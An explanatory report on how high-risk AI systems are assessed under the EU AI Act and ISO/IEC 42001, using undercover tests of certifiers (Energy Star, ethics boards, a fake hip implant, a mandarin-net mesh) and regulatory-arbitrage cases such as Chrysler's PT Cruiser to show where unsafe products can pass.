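The legislators anticipated that standards could be flawed. If a company doesn't fix a non-compliant system and an authority restricts it, Article 79 requires the authority to indicate whether "shortcomings in the harmonised standards" were a cause of the non-compliance. If the Commission reviews the restriction and agrees that they were, it must start the EU's procedure for objecting to a standard.

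### A self-assessment in practice

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives a detailed account of a self-assessment of a high-risk system. The system was the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes according to the emotion it detects. The researchers used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which is a long questionnaire covering six dimensions of trustworthiness. They assessed only reliability and fairness. Other dimensions also carried a medium risk, but the researchers had no time to assess them.

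They began by rebuilding the installation's original model, which sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, but its average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four options. The training data also carried no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness. The researchers added labels and more images, built a larger network and tested again. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and average confidence rose to 79%. They counted the extra confidence as a gain in reliability, but the new model was overconfident because its average confidence exceeded its accuracy.

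The new model's accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between men and women and by 7.9 between racial groups, which the researchers considered acceptable. But it was right only 46% of the time for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers couldn't find more training images of older faces, and they argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that in other settings the problem would need fixing before certification.

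This is the emergency-call problem on a smaller scale, except that Autischer and colleagues looked for the group on which the system performed poorly and published what they found. Their defence also has some basis in the Act, because Article 10's data requirements depend on the system's "intended purpose" and, where applicable, the people on whom its provider intends it to be used. An art gallery can perhaps say that it isn't aimed at the over-70s, but an emergency line has to serve people with unusual heart attacks.

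Autischer and colleagues concluded that the catalogue was a valuable guide for developers and that technical tests revealed problems that documentation alone could miss. They did not claim to have shown compliance with the Act. The catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, and filling it in is not the procedure the Act prescribes. They also could not certify this system themselves under the Act, because emotion recognition falls under biometrics, where a provider without harmonised standards needs a notified body. The exercise is weak evidence of how a company under commercial pressure would behave, because the developers were assessing their own small model and had no sales at stake.

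### Article 82 and how an authority finds out

Suppose an authority investigates the emergency software and accepts that the unaware provider complied. Article 82, which covers compliant systems that present a risk, still requires the authority to act after consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights. The article calls for "all appropriate measures" but doesn't list them. The authority could presumably order the provider to retrain the software, send certain calls to a nurse, or stop supplying the system until it had fixed the problem. The provider must then correct every copy on the EU market, including those in other member states. The authority sets the deadline, without the limit of 15 working days that applies to companies that broke the rules. When the Commission reviews the order, it may propose different measures.

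None of this begins until the authority has "sufficient reason" to think the software is dangerous. The 900 misranked calls amount to two or three a day, among more than 270, and perhaps in several cities. Some of the patients will recover anyway. If one dies, the cause of death is a heart attack, which doesn't point to the software. Someone would have to match the hospital's diagnosis to the original call, see that the software had ranked it low, and rule out other explanations, such as a shortage of ambulances. Even then, a single case could be an ordinary mistake that any system might make, and it would take dozens of cases to show a pattern.

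The Act's reporting duties depend on somebody linking the harm to the software. A provider must report a death that its system caused, even indirectly, within ten days of becoming aware of it, and most other serious incidents within 15 days. The provider's monitoring after the sale relies largely on data from its customers. The emergency service must monitor the software "on the basis of the instructions for use", which don't mention atypical heart attacks. Relatives can complain to the authority under Article 85, but they would first have to know that software ranked the call.

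The provider knows about the risk and could make this investigation unnecessary by disclosing it. Under Article 20, a provider that becomes aware of such a risk must immediately investigate it and inform the authorities, so the company commits another breach by staying silent after the sale. If it does stay silent, the logs may be deleted before anyone examines them. Providers and emergency services have to keep them for a period "appropriate" to the system's purpose, which can be as short as six months. A hospital that studied its missed heart attacks a year later might have no way to tell how the software had ranked the calls.

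## What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks

The Act's high-risk duties won't apply to the emergency-call software until December 2027, but its maker can already pay an outside auditor to check the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and then advertise the certificate. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published this management-system standard in December 2023. It covers an organisation's processes rather than its products. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products. An ambulance service comparing suppliers could easily mistake such a certificate for a verdict on the software.

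### Clauses 4 to 10 and the Annex A controls

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the organisation to describe its situation, identify who has a stake in its AI, and set the scope of its management system. Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6, on planning, matters most for safety. It requires the organisation to decide which risks it will accept, assess the risks it faces, choose how to treat them, and consider what its systems could do to individuals, groups and society. Clause 7 covers staff competence, communication and records. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it planned, clause 9 to monitor and audit itself, and clause 10 to correct the problems it finds.

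Annex A adds a list of controls, which are specific measures such as keeping event logs, checking data quality or telling users about incidents. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 of them under nine objectives. One control covers testing. It requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate a system, and by what criteria, but it does not set a score that the system must reach.

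An organisation doesn't have to apply all 38 controls. It compares its own risk treatment with the list, then writes a statement of applicability, where it lists the controls it needs and explains why it included or left out each one. For example, a firm that buys no data, models or software might leave out the controls on suppliers.

The organisation therefore has a large say in its own audit. It sets the scope, decides how much risk is too much, and selects the controls. The auditor can challenge its reasons but has no external risk limit to hold the organisation to. As Dhiman explains, the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

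### From application to certificate

The company picks and pays its certifier. A careful company picks an accredited one, meaning an accreditation body, usually a national one, has checked the certifier. Accredited certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and internal audit results, and decides whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, usually on site, auditors interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick one software release and ask for its risk assessment, its test report and the name of the manager who approved it.

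Sampling keeps the cost of an audit down, but it means auditors miss some failures. If the company released 40 updates in a year and skipped its own procedure for one of them, an auditor who picks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of choosing that one.

Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works at all, and the certifier can't issue a certificate until the company has corrected it. For a minor one, a credible plan to correct it is enough. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the company. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full audit before renewal.

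AI-specific rules for certifiers came later than ISO/IEC 42001 itself. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for anyone who audits AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the standard sets competence criteria for certifiers' staff because this is a new certification market. An auditor with ten years' experience in information security may never have read a model's test report. According to IEC (2025), the added requirements support certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability. They improve the audit of the organisation, but the audit still doesn't test the product.

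ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certified company to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or to use it in any way that people could take to mean that the product conforms. This rule is easier to apply to manufactured goods than to software, which often has no packaging. A badge on the web page that sells the software comes close to what the rule forbids.

### Where a dangerous product could pass

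Suppose the emergency-call company applies for a certificate without knowing that its software ranks only 55% of atypical heart attacks correctly. The simplest way to pass is to leave this software out. The company could certify only the team that runs its customer-support chatbot, and any buyer who read the scope printed on the certificate would see this.

If the software is in scope, the company can still produce something for every clause:

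| Clause | What the company can show | What an honest auditor could object to |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3, scope | A document naming the products and teams covered | It omits a team that a covered product depends on |
| 6.1.1, risk criteria | A target of 95% overall accuracy | The target weighs a sprained ankle and a heart attack equally |
| 6.1.2, risk assessment | A list of hazards from experienced dispatchers | Nobody consulted a doctor |
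| 6.1.3, statement of applicability | A reason for each omitted control | It omits supplier controls, yet the company buys in its speech recognition |
| 6.1.4, impact assessment | A completed form on the effects of wrong rankings | The form doesn't consider which patients the mistakes affect |
| 9.1, monitoring | Monthly accuracy figures | The figures don't draw on hospital diagnoses |

The impact assessment gives the auditor the best chance of finding the problem, because it has to cover consequences for people rather than for the company. An auditor who asked which callers would die if the ranking was wrong, and how often that happened, would get no good answer and could record a nonconformity. One who knew software but no medicine might see a completed form and move on. Both would be judging whether the company has a sound way of looking for hazards, and neither would run the software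 on past calls, so the 55% would be discovered only if the company then measured it.

A company that already knew about the 55% could hide the analysis, but that would break the requirements to keep the results of risk assessments and to act on known failures. An auditor would discover this only if the audit sample included the missing analysis or an engineer mentioned it in an interview. Documents can differ widely from practice, as they did at a French breast-implant maker whose quality system was certified.

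The company could instead record the 55% openly, note that the software beats human dispatchers overall, and have a senior manager accept the remaining risk, as clause 6.1.3 allows. The auditor could object if this contradicted the company's AI policy, its impact assessment or a law it had undertaken to follow. Otherwise the auditor would have little to cite, because no clause sets a minimum that 55% would fail to meet. Doing nothing about the risk would breach Article 9(5) of the AI Act but may be acceptable under ISO/IEC 42001 if the decision is well documented, which would make it the voluntary standard's equivalent of a lawful gap.

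### Adding a diagnosis of the system

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to get more information from the same audit evidence. They work on AI that controls physical machines, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. An engineer can't tell which part of such a machine to worry about from a list of nonconformities sorted by clause.

The method breaks clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. For each one, an assessor codes the evidence, and 26 rules turn the coding into an ordinary audit finding, such as conformity or a minor or major nonconformity. The method keeps that finding unchanged and adds four things. The first is the finding's location, which is either the organisation's governance or one of seven layers of the machine, from its moving parts and sensors up to the people who supervise it. The assessor also scores the practice from 0 to 4 on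 five dimensions, including how well the organisation monitors it and improves it. The rules then set a target level, which is higher where a failure could do more harm, and recommend an action.

The researchers first ran the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that builds and operates mobile robots. They gave it good physical safety, with an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances, but poor management of its AI. Nobody monitored how the models performed in service, and the company had only partly checked a perception model from a supplier. Its management system also excluded the communication network that carried the robots' stop commands.

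Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%, but seven of the other findings were major nonconformities, any one of which would hold up a real certificate. Of the 143 conforming answers, only 49, or 34%, reached what the researchers call high assurance, an average of at least 2.5 on monitoring, improvement and coordination between layers. Other ways of setting the threshold gave between 22% and 46%. Since Surve and colleagues invented the company and defined the measure, these figures don't show how common the problem is in real firms. A low score also means that the evidence is thin, not necessarily that the control fails. The split of questions is more informative about the audit itself, since 127 of the 159 concerned Meridian's governance and 32 covered all seven layers of the robots.

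The researchers then applied their questions to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Using public reports, the researchers could answer 51 of their questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities.

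Two of these findings, both major, show what the method adds. One, under clause 7.4, concerned how Cruise communicated and disclosed what had happened. The method placed it in governance, so it led to better disclosure. The other, under clause 8.1, concerned the decision to move after a collision. The method placed it in the layer that makes driving decisions, so it led to tests of whether the car stays still after hitting someone. Other findings concerned the sensors, which had lost track of the pedestrian, and the remote staff, who couldn't intervene before the taxi had finished pulling over.

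The Cruise exercise can't show that an audit would have prevented the accident. The assessor already knew the outcome, and crash reports mostly describe failures, which is why Surve and colleagues call the 50 nonconformities expected. Another 108 of the 159 questions had no answer in the public record. No auditor could have certified Cruise before the accident, because it happened two months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. One analyst derived all the questions, and the researchers haven't tested whether two assessors would classify the same evidence the same way. They present the method as a guide to where technical testing should follow, not as a replacement for it.

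### What management systems improve

The case for ISO/IEC 42001 is that many failures start because nobody is responsible. A certified company has to name the person who owns a risk, keep records, audit itself and act on problems it finds. If a hospital complained to the emergency-call company about missed heart attacks, clause 10 would require the company to look for the cause and check for similar cases. A company with no such system might apologise and close the ticket without investigating.

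Studies of older management-system standards provide some evidence that this works. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their emissions more than those without certification, even after the researchers allowed for each facility's record and for the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to join. The evidence on ISO 9001, the quality standard, is more mixed. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive and grew faster than similar companies that didn't, but the total cost of injuries to their workers did not clearly fall.

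Neither result transfers easily to AI. A factory already measures its emissions, and a management system is good at getting people to reduce a number they can see. But the emergency-call company has no such number for atypical heart attacks. ISO/IEC 42001 is also too new to have a long record. As of early December 2026, no three-year certificate could have run its full term.

### Why the AI Act gives the certificate no special weight

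ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission hasn't cited it in the Official Journal. During the European Ombudsman's investigation into how the AI standards are made, the Commission said that it reviews each standard it has requested before citing it. CEN and CENELEC are considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, gives a publication date of January 2028. Even if they adopt it, the Commission would still have to cite it before it gave a presumption of conformity.

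The Joint Research Centre also considers ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the Act in both objectives and approach. It argues that international AI standards tend to protect the organisation's goals, such as revenue or reputation, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. This is slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which does require an assessment of effects on people, but the organisation decides how much those effects count. The Act's requirements also apply to each high-risk system, so a certificate for the company as a whole can't substitute for meeting them.

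EN 18286:2026, the standard that CEN and CENELEC wrote for Article 17, does give a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 covers organisations that provide AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 is also open to those that only use them. CEN and CENELEC based EN 18286 on the provider's legal duties rather than on goals that the organisation sets for itself. The Joint Research Centre had asked for a standard focused on the product and the risks that the Act addresses, though it thought some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were worth borrowing.

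Following EN 18286 would still not establish that the emergency-call software is safe enough. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption that its quality-management system complies, but it has to show separately that it found the foreseeable risks, as Article 9 requires, and that the software's accuracy is appropriate, as Article 15 requires.

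## Undercover submissions of unsafe products to real certifiers

Investigators can test how carefully an assessor reads a file by inventing a product that ought to fail and applying for approval. They can't learn this from the standard itself. Government investigators and journalists have tried this with household appliances, a clinical trial, radioactive materials, a hip implant and a pelvic mesh. None of these involved AI, but the last two went to notified bodies, the kind of organisation that will assess some high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. Because the investigators wrote the applications themselves, they knew what was wrong with each one, which people usually don't know about a certified product.

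### Twenty imaginary appliances

The petrol-powered alarm clock was part of a larger test. Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO invented four manufacturers and applied on their behalf to Energy Star, the US government's voluntary label for energy-efficient goods. Each firm consisted of a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became official partners of the programme within two weeks, and nobody telephoned or visited them. The investigators then submitted 20 products. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

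The investigators had no products to measure, so they invented efficiency figures that met the programme's requirements. They started with numbers close to those of real products and later made larger claims. They said their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the programme's list. An official thought this excessive and asked them to confirm it. They repeated the claim by e-mail, without evidence, and got the certification. Nobody queried a similar claim for a heat pump, and a computer monitor was certified in half an hour.

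An online tool checked the numbers in the clock's application and would have referred it to a person only if a figure looked odd. The figures looked plausible. The tool didn't check the marketing text, which called the clock "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet".

Only four of the 20 products needed any verification by an outside organisation, and these four are the most informative part of the test:

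| Product | Outside check required | What officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | Listing by a trade institute that tests fans | Asked the institute, which had never tested it | Rejected |
| Fluorescent bulb | Results from an accredited laboratory | Followed up and found none | Rejected |
| Room air cleaner | File number from a safety-testing laboratory | Accepted an e-mail saying that it met the standard | Certified |
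| Decorative lights | Results from an accredited laboratory | Had not replied by the end of the test | No decision |

The fan and the bulb failed because officials didn't take the applicant's word. They did take its word for the air cleaner, although the investigators had left the file number blank and the picture on the firm's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Nobody contacted the outside tester, so the outside test gave no protection. The missing file number concerned a safety standard for ozone emissions, which means officials had skipped a safety check as well as an efficiency check.

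The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy, which ran the programme together, accepted that it relied mainly on manufacturers' honesty. Their officials argued that other controls worked after the sale, including tests of products already on the market and complaints from rival firms. Rivals' complaints had indeed led the department to look into how LG tested its refrigerators, and it later ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. GAO tested none of these later controls, but the EPA admitted that the tests after sale covered only products that sold in large numbers.

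Officials also expected the threat of prosecution for false statements to deter fraud, though the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code. By the time GAO reported, the EPA planned to have independent laboratories test most kinds of product before certification.

An investigator could not test a certifier by submitting unsafe CV-sorting software under the AI Act, because the provider assesses its own compliance.

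### A sham trial and a sham ethics board

GAO had used similar methods a year earlier on institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether American researchers may experiment on people. Many boards belong to universities, but others are independent and private. Kutz, who headed GAO's special investigations, reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (2009).

The investigators made up a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) examples of products that carry a significant risk. The investigators forged the researcher's CV and medical licence and cited animal studies that never took place. They then sent their plan for a human trial to three independent boards.

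One board asked for little more than a consent form in simpler language. Its members then voted unanimously to approve the trial, and their minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Because of this, the members didn't assess the risk further, although a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. They also didn't ask to see the animal studies.

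The other two boards turned the plan down. They sent back so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical training, gave up and withdrew. One board asked for the animal results, and its manager worried that the device could cause a serious infection. A member of the other board called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

This is better evidence about assessors than the Energy Star test, because three boards judged the same plan. None of them questioned the forged CV or licence. The two that refused had noticed that the plan contained no good evidence that the device was safe, but they hadn't caught the applicant lying. The board that approved the plan could have noticed the lack of evidence too. The comparison isn't perfect, since Kutz mentions the false FDA clearance only in connection with that board.

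The investigators also chose these three boards because their initial paperwork looked lighter than other boards' paperwork, so one approval in three tries doesn't show how lenient boards are in general. Still, real researchers had named the lenient board as their reviewer in more than 70 filings with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and it had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies.

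Before sending out the trial plan, GAO had set up an ethics board with invented officers and a mailbox, and registered it with HHS through an online form. It advertised the board as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent in a plan to add one of its clinics to a trial that involved invasive surgery. GAO replied that it couldn't take the work and destroyed the documents. The board could have approved the plan without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates, so stricter checks on registration would not have helped with that trial.

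The sham device company also named the sham board as its reviewer in a formal undertaking to follow the federal rules on research, and HHS approved the undertaking. Researchers need this approval before they can receive federal money for human trials. HHS officials said that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 undertakings a month and did not check whether the information in them was true. They said more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because a fraud would probably come to light when the company applied for funding.

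That answer overlooked that a company could also use the approval to win trust. The investigators had put their HHS number on the device company's website, and staff at one of the boards that refused the trial said the number had made the company look credible. New rules were about to require more boards to register and supply more information, but HHS did not offer to verify any of it.

### Three attempts to buy radioactive material

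GAO has repeatedly tested the licensing of radioactive materials, so its results give some idea of whether fixes to the process last. In 2007 its investigators obtained a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a sham company. They altered the licence to remove the quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. In 2016 they tried with three sham companies and got a licence for one. In 2022 they used forged licences to buy material from two vendors.

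The regulators had become harder to fool by 2016, although investigators still obtained one licence in three attempts, a poor result for material that could go into a dirty bomb. The sellers' weakness lasted longer. In both 2007 and 2022, companies accepted a doctored document that they could have found to be false by asking the authority that had supposedly issued it. The 2022 investigators bypassed the licensing process, so their success doesn't show whether the improvements to it had held.

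### A recalled hip under a new name

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the notified bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. Their reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and sought certification for an artificial hip called the Changi TMH (Total Metal Hip). Experts had modelled it on a hip recalled in 2010 for safety reasons. In joints of this type, metal rubs against metal, and the debris can damage the surrounding tissue and bone.

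The company was fictitious, but its application disclosed the hazard. According to the *BMJ*'s press release, published by Medical Xpress as *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the dossier stated that tests had shown that the hip produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

The reporters asked 14 notified bodies in five countries what certification would cost and were quoted prices from €2,750 to €50,000. Some competed on speed and on how rarely their clients failed, and only a few would have insisted on a clinical study. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters that ITC was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. EVPU, in Slovakia, was willing to "cross the line" by advising on the application it would assess, which European rules forbid. Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a specialist news site,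 reported in its summary of the *BMJ* article that only four of the 14 had raised concerns about the type of implant.

No notified body issued a certificate. *Undercover action*, by Godlee (2012), the *BMJ*'s editor at the time, gives the clearest account of how far the application got. The reporters eventually submitted the dossier to one notified body, which was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, identifies this body as EVPU and calls the approval provisional.

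Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, in the Czech Republic. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) describes bodies in both countries as "prepared to approve" the hip. If Godlee is right that only one body received the dossier, the Czech body probably only gave encouragement in conversation.

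Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports the notified bodies' replies. EVPU declined to comment, and ITC said it had complied with the law. SGS, whose Budapest office had advised the reporters on selling a Chinese-made hip under a European firm's name, said its technical review would have found the problem and it would have refused the CE mark. Hungary's health authority investigated the notified bodies there. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources announced that the notified bodies had known about the risks and had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data about the hip.

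These replies are partly convincing for the bodies that never received the dossier, since a salesman who wants a client may promise things that the firm's engineers would later refuse. But they don't explain why the one body that did receive it accepted the design, even though the dossier disclosed toxic metal ions. Only manufacturing paperwork and a factory visit remained. The visit would have exposed the hoax because there was no factory, but a real manufacturer could have passed it with the same hip.

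This could have been a missed breach or a lawful gap, depending on how one reads the law at the time. European rules required an implant to meet "essential requirements", which covered whether its materials were safe inside the body, so an assessor who approved this hip would seem to have missed a breach. But the rules on evidence were loose, and a manufacturer could argue that its implant resembled others on the market instead of testing it in patients, as the American firm Zimmer did with an all-metal hip in 2003. A notified body could have defended its approval by pointing to the metal hips already on sale.

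The *BMJ*'s ethics committee had approved the deception. Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary, responded by calling the weakness in the system "completely unacceptable". The European Commission had proposed stricter rules a month before the story appeared, so the test added pressure for a reform already under way.

### A mandarin net and nine real meshes

Surgeons sometimes implant a plastic mesh to treat prolapse, in which the pelvic organs slip out of place. Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch consumer programme *Radar*, received a letter from a woman whose mesh had left her in terrible pain. Schouten and her colleagues then cut up the net from a bag of mandarins, photographed it and presented it to certifiers as a new pelvic mesh. In ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed*, she recalls the certifiers saying they saw no problem with selling it.

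*Radar* broadcast the story on 1 December 2014. The next day an opposition MP, Renske Leijten, brought a net of mandarins into parliament and said it could get a certificate for implantation under European rules. According to the transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the health minister, Edith Schippers, replied that the programme had clearly shown that the system had failed. She promised to look for further safeguards but warned that EU law would not allow an extra Dutch test for devices already approved elsewhere in Europe.

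The programme had not shown that the net could get a certificate, since nobody issued one, and TÜV Austria disputed that anyone had come close. In *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014), the company explained that it had only reviewed the documents and had raised 14 objections to them. The file contained no analysis of the product's risks and no proof that the mesh met the essential requirements, and its clinical evaluation was too poor to pass on to a medical expert. The invented manufacturer never commissioned the full assessment, which would have taken at least 80 hours, and never supplied a sample despite several requests. TÜV Austria added that its list of objections was visible on screen for about twenty seconds, but the narrator didn't mention it.

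BSI, another of the certifiers, objected to how the programme used its material. Its statement in Radar's *Reactie* says the hidden-camera footage came from a three-day training course and that the programme cut it to less than three minutes.

TÜV Austria had an interest in defending itself, but a written list of 14 objections is hard to reconcile with "no problem". Other parts of its defence are less reassuring. By its own account, its expert had called the faults mostly formal and had said that only one file in 250 failed. The company explained that manufacturers normally correct their faults until they pass, and that the single failure was a firm that gave up. If so, a manufacturer with better paperwork would have got further with the net, and *Radar* ended its test too early to show whether an expert would have stopped it.

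Real pelvic meshes provide firmer evidence. The Dutch health inspectorate asked RIVM, the national institute for public health, to re-examine the meshes' technical files. RIVM identified the meshes Dutch doctors were using and examined nine that had been implanted in 2018. No one had planted false claims in the files to test assessors.

RIVM's *Beoordeling van technische dossiers van twee transvaginale bekkenbodemmatjes* (2020), an interim review of the technical files for two transvaginal meshes, found large shortcomings in both. Each manufacturer had based its clinical evaluation on data from other products without adequately showing that those products were equivalent to its own. A notified body had suspended the certificate of one mesh, BSC Mesh, in November 2019. RIVM's full review found shortcomings in all nine files and concluded that the manufacturers had not properly substantiated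 the safety and performance of their meshes.

RIVM pointed out that a bad file doesn't prove the product is bad. One manufacturer replied that the findings had no effect on the legal approval of its mesh, Calistar S, and that it remained fully confident in its products. Others told RIVM they were improving their files, and some said their notified bodies had since audited the files again and found the new versions compliant. RIVM's reviewers also knew by then that meshes had injured women, which may have made them stricter than the original assessors.

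Even so, nine out of nine is a striking result, and it comes from meshes that surgeons were already implanting rather than from a handful of certifiers that a reporter thought might be careless. An assessor could have found the fault by reading the files, since a file that relies on another product's data has to explain why the two products are alike.

### False statements and disclosed hazards

Most of GAO's approvals involved breaches that officials or assessors missed because they believed lies in the applications. These approvals are therefore little evidence of whether the requirements would stop a dangerous product whose maker told the truth. In several cases, one check outside the application file would have exposed the lie, such as a call to the safety laboratory or a search of the FDA's database. The company that hides its analysis of the emergency-call software would be harder to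 catch, because no register lists the tests that a company ran but did not report.

The hip is stronger evidence because the dossier disclosed the hazard. Better fraud detection would have exposed the fake company, but it wouldn't have made the assessor take the metal ions more seriously. GAO's proposed trial is the next strongest, since two boards saw the danger in a plan that the third approved. The submission for the petrol-powered clock also disclosed the problem, but the clock could at worst have embarrassed the programme. The AI equivalent of the hip would be an application that reported the 55% accuracy on atypical heart attacks and still asked a notified body to approve the software.

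None of the undercover investigators chose their targets at random. GAO selected ethics boards that required little paperwork and chose appliances partly for the controls it wanted to test. The reporters seeking approval for a hip implant visited 14 of 78 notified bodies and submitted the dossier to one. Energy Star's certification of 15 out of 20 appliances is therefore not a reliable estimate of its overall failure rate, and a sample that small would have a wide margin of error even if it were random.

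A manufacturer hiding a flaw in its product wouldn't choose a notified body at random either. It could ask a dozen for quotations, drop the ones that wanted a clinical study, and apply to the most accommodating. A certificate from that one would let it sell throughout the EU, however careful the others were.

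## Firms that reshaped products to meet a lighter rule

A firm can sometimes avoid a strict rule by changing its product until a lighter rule applies, while leaving the product's substance much the same. This is called regulatory arbitrage, and carmakers, banks and a chip designer have all done it.

Yew and colleagues cite a vehicle case as a precedent for what AI firms might do under the AI Act, but they seem to have merged two cases. Their table describes a Chrysler that qualified as a light truck because of its wheel spacing, and says the company imported it as a passenger car before tearing out its seats. Chrysler's car qualified as a truck because of its floor and removable seats. Ford, not Chrysler, imported vehicles with seats and then tore them out.

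### The PT Cruiser's flat floor

US law sets a minimum average fuel economy for each manufacturer's fleet, with a lower minimum for light trucks than for cars. When Chrysler launched the PT Cruiser in 2000, cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and light trucks 20.7, according to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), one of several ways a vehicle could count as a light truck was to have seats that the owner could remove, with simple tools at most, to leave a flat, floor-level surface running to the back. This test had little to do with size or weight. The definitions dated from the 1970s, when light trucks were about 20% of the market, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. By the time of the PT Cruiser's success, their share was rising toward half.

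Chrysler built the PT Cruiser on the platform of a small car, the Dodge Neon. It flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable, which was enough for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the fuel-economy programme, to classify the vehicle as a light truck. The EPA, which regulates exhaust pollution, still treated it as a car.

The PT Cruiser got 27 miles per gallon, which would have pulled Chrysler's car average slightly below the standard but raised its truck average considerably. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told CBS News that each one sold let the company sell "one more giant gas guzzler". This slightly overstated the effect. The law averages fuel used per mile, so one PT Cruiser and one 15-mpg SUV together average 19.3 mpg, which is still below the truck standard. One PT Cruiser could make up for one truck that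 got about 16.8 mpg. How much extra petrol Americans burned as a result is unknown, because Chrysler might have sold many of those trucks anyway and paid the fines.

Chrysler soon tried the approach again with the Dodge Magnum, a station wagon. WardsAuto's *Magnum Classified As Truck* (2003) reported that the company expected the Magnum to qualify as a truck because its seats folded flat.

NHTSA responded in 2006 with *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008-2011*, which limited the flat-floor route to vehicles with at least three rows of seats as standard. The agency named the PT Cruiser as one that would lose its truck status. It had considered requiring a minimum cargo volume instead, but thought firms would find a third row harder to game. Small cars lack the headroom for a third row, and the redesign would cost more than truck status was worth. The same rule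 began setting each truck's target by its "footprint", the wheelbase multiplied by the distance between the left and right wheels. Smaller trucks got tougher targets, which reduced the reward for calling a small car a truck.

NHTSA first proposed extending the flat-floor route to seats that fold away instead of coming out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected that this would widen the loophole. In the final rule, the agency added the three-row test to keep station wagons and hatchbacks from qualifying as trucks, but it still counted minivans as trucks because they carry more people and cargo than cars. By its figures, most of the minivans had 120 to 149 cubic feet of cargo space, compared with 50 to 73 for the station wagons it listed.

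The new definition came too late to reclassify the PT Cruiser, the car that had prompted it. To protect manufacturers' product plans, NHTSA let them use the old definition until model year 2012. A spokesman told Mayne (2006), in *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*, that the PT Cruiser would not count as a truck if it were still around in its existing form five years later. But Chrysler made it only for model years 2001 to 2010, according to the car-buying site Autobytel.

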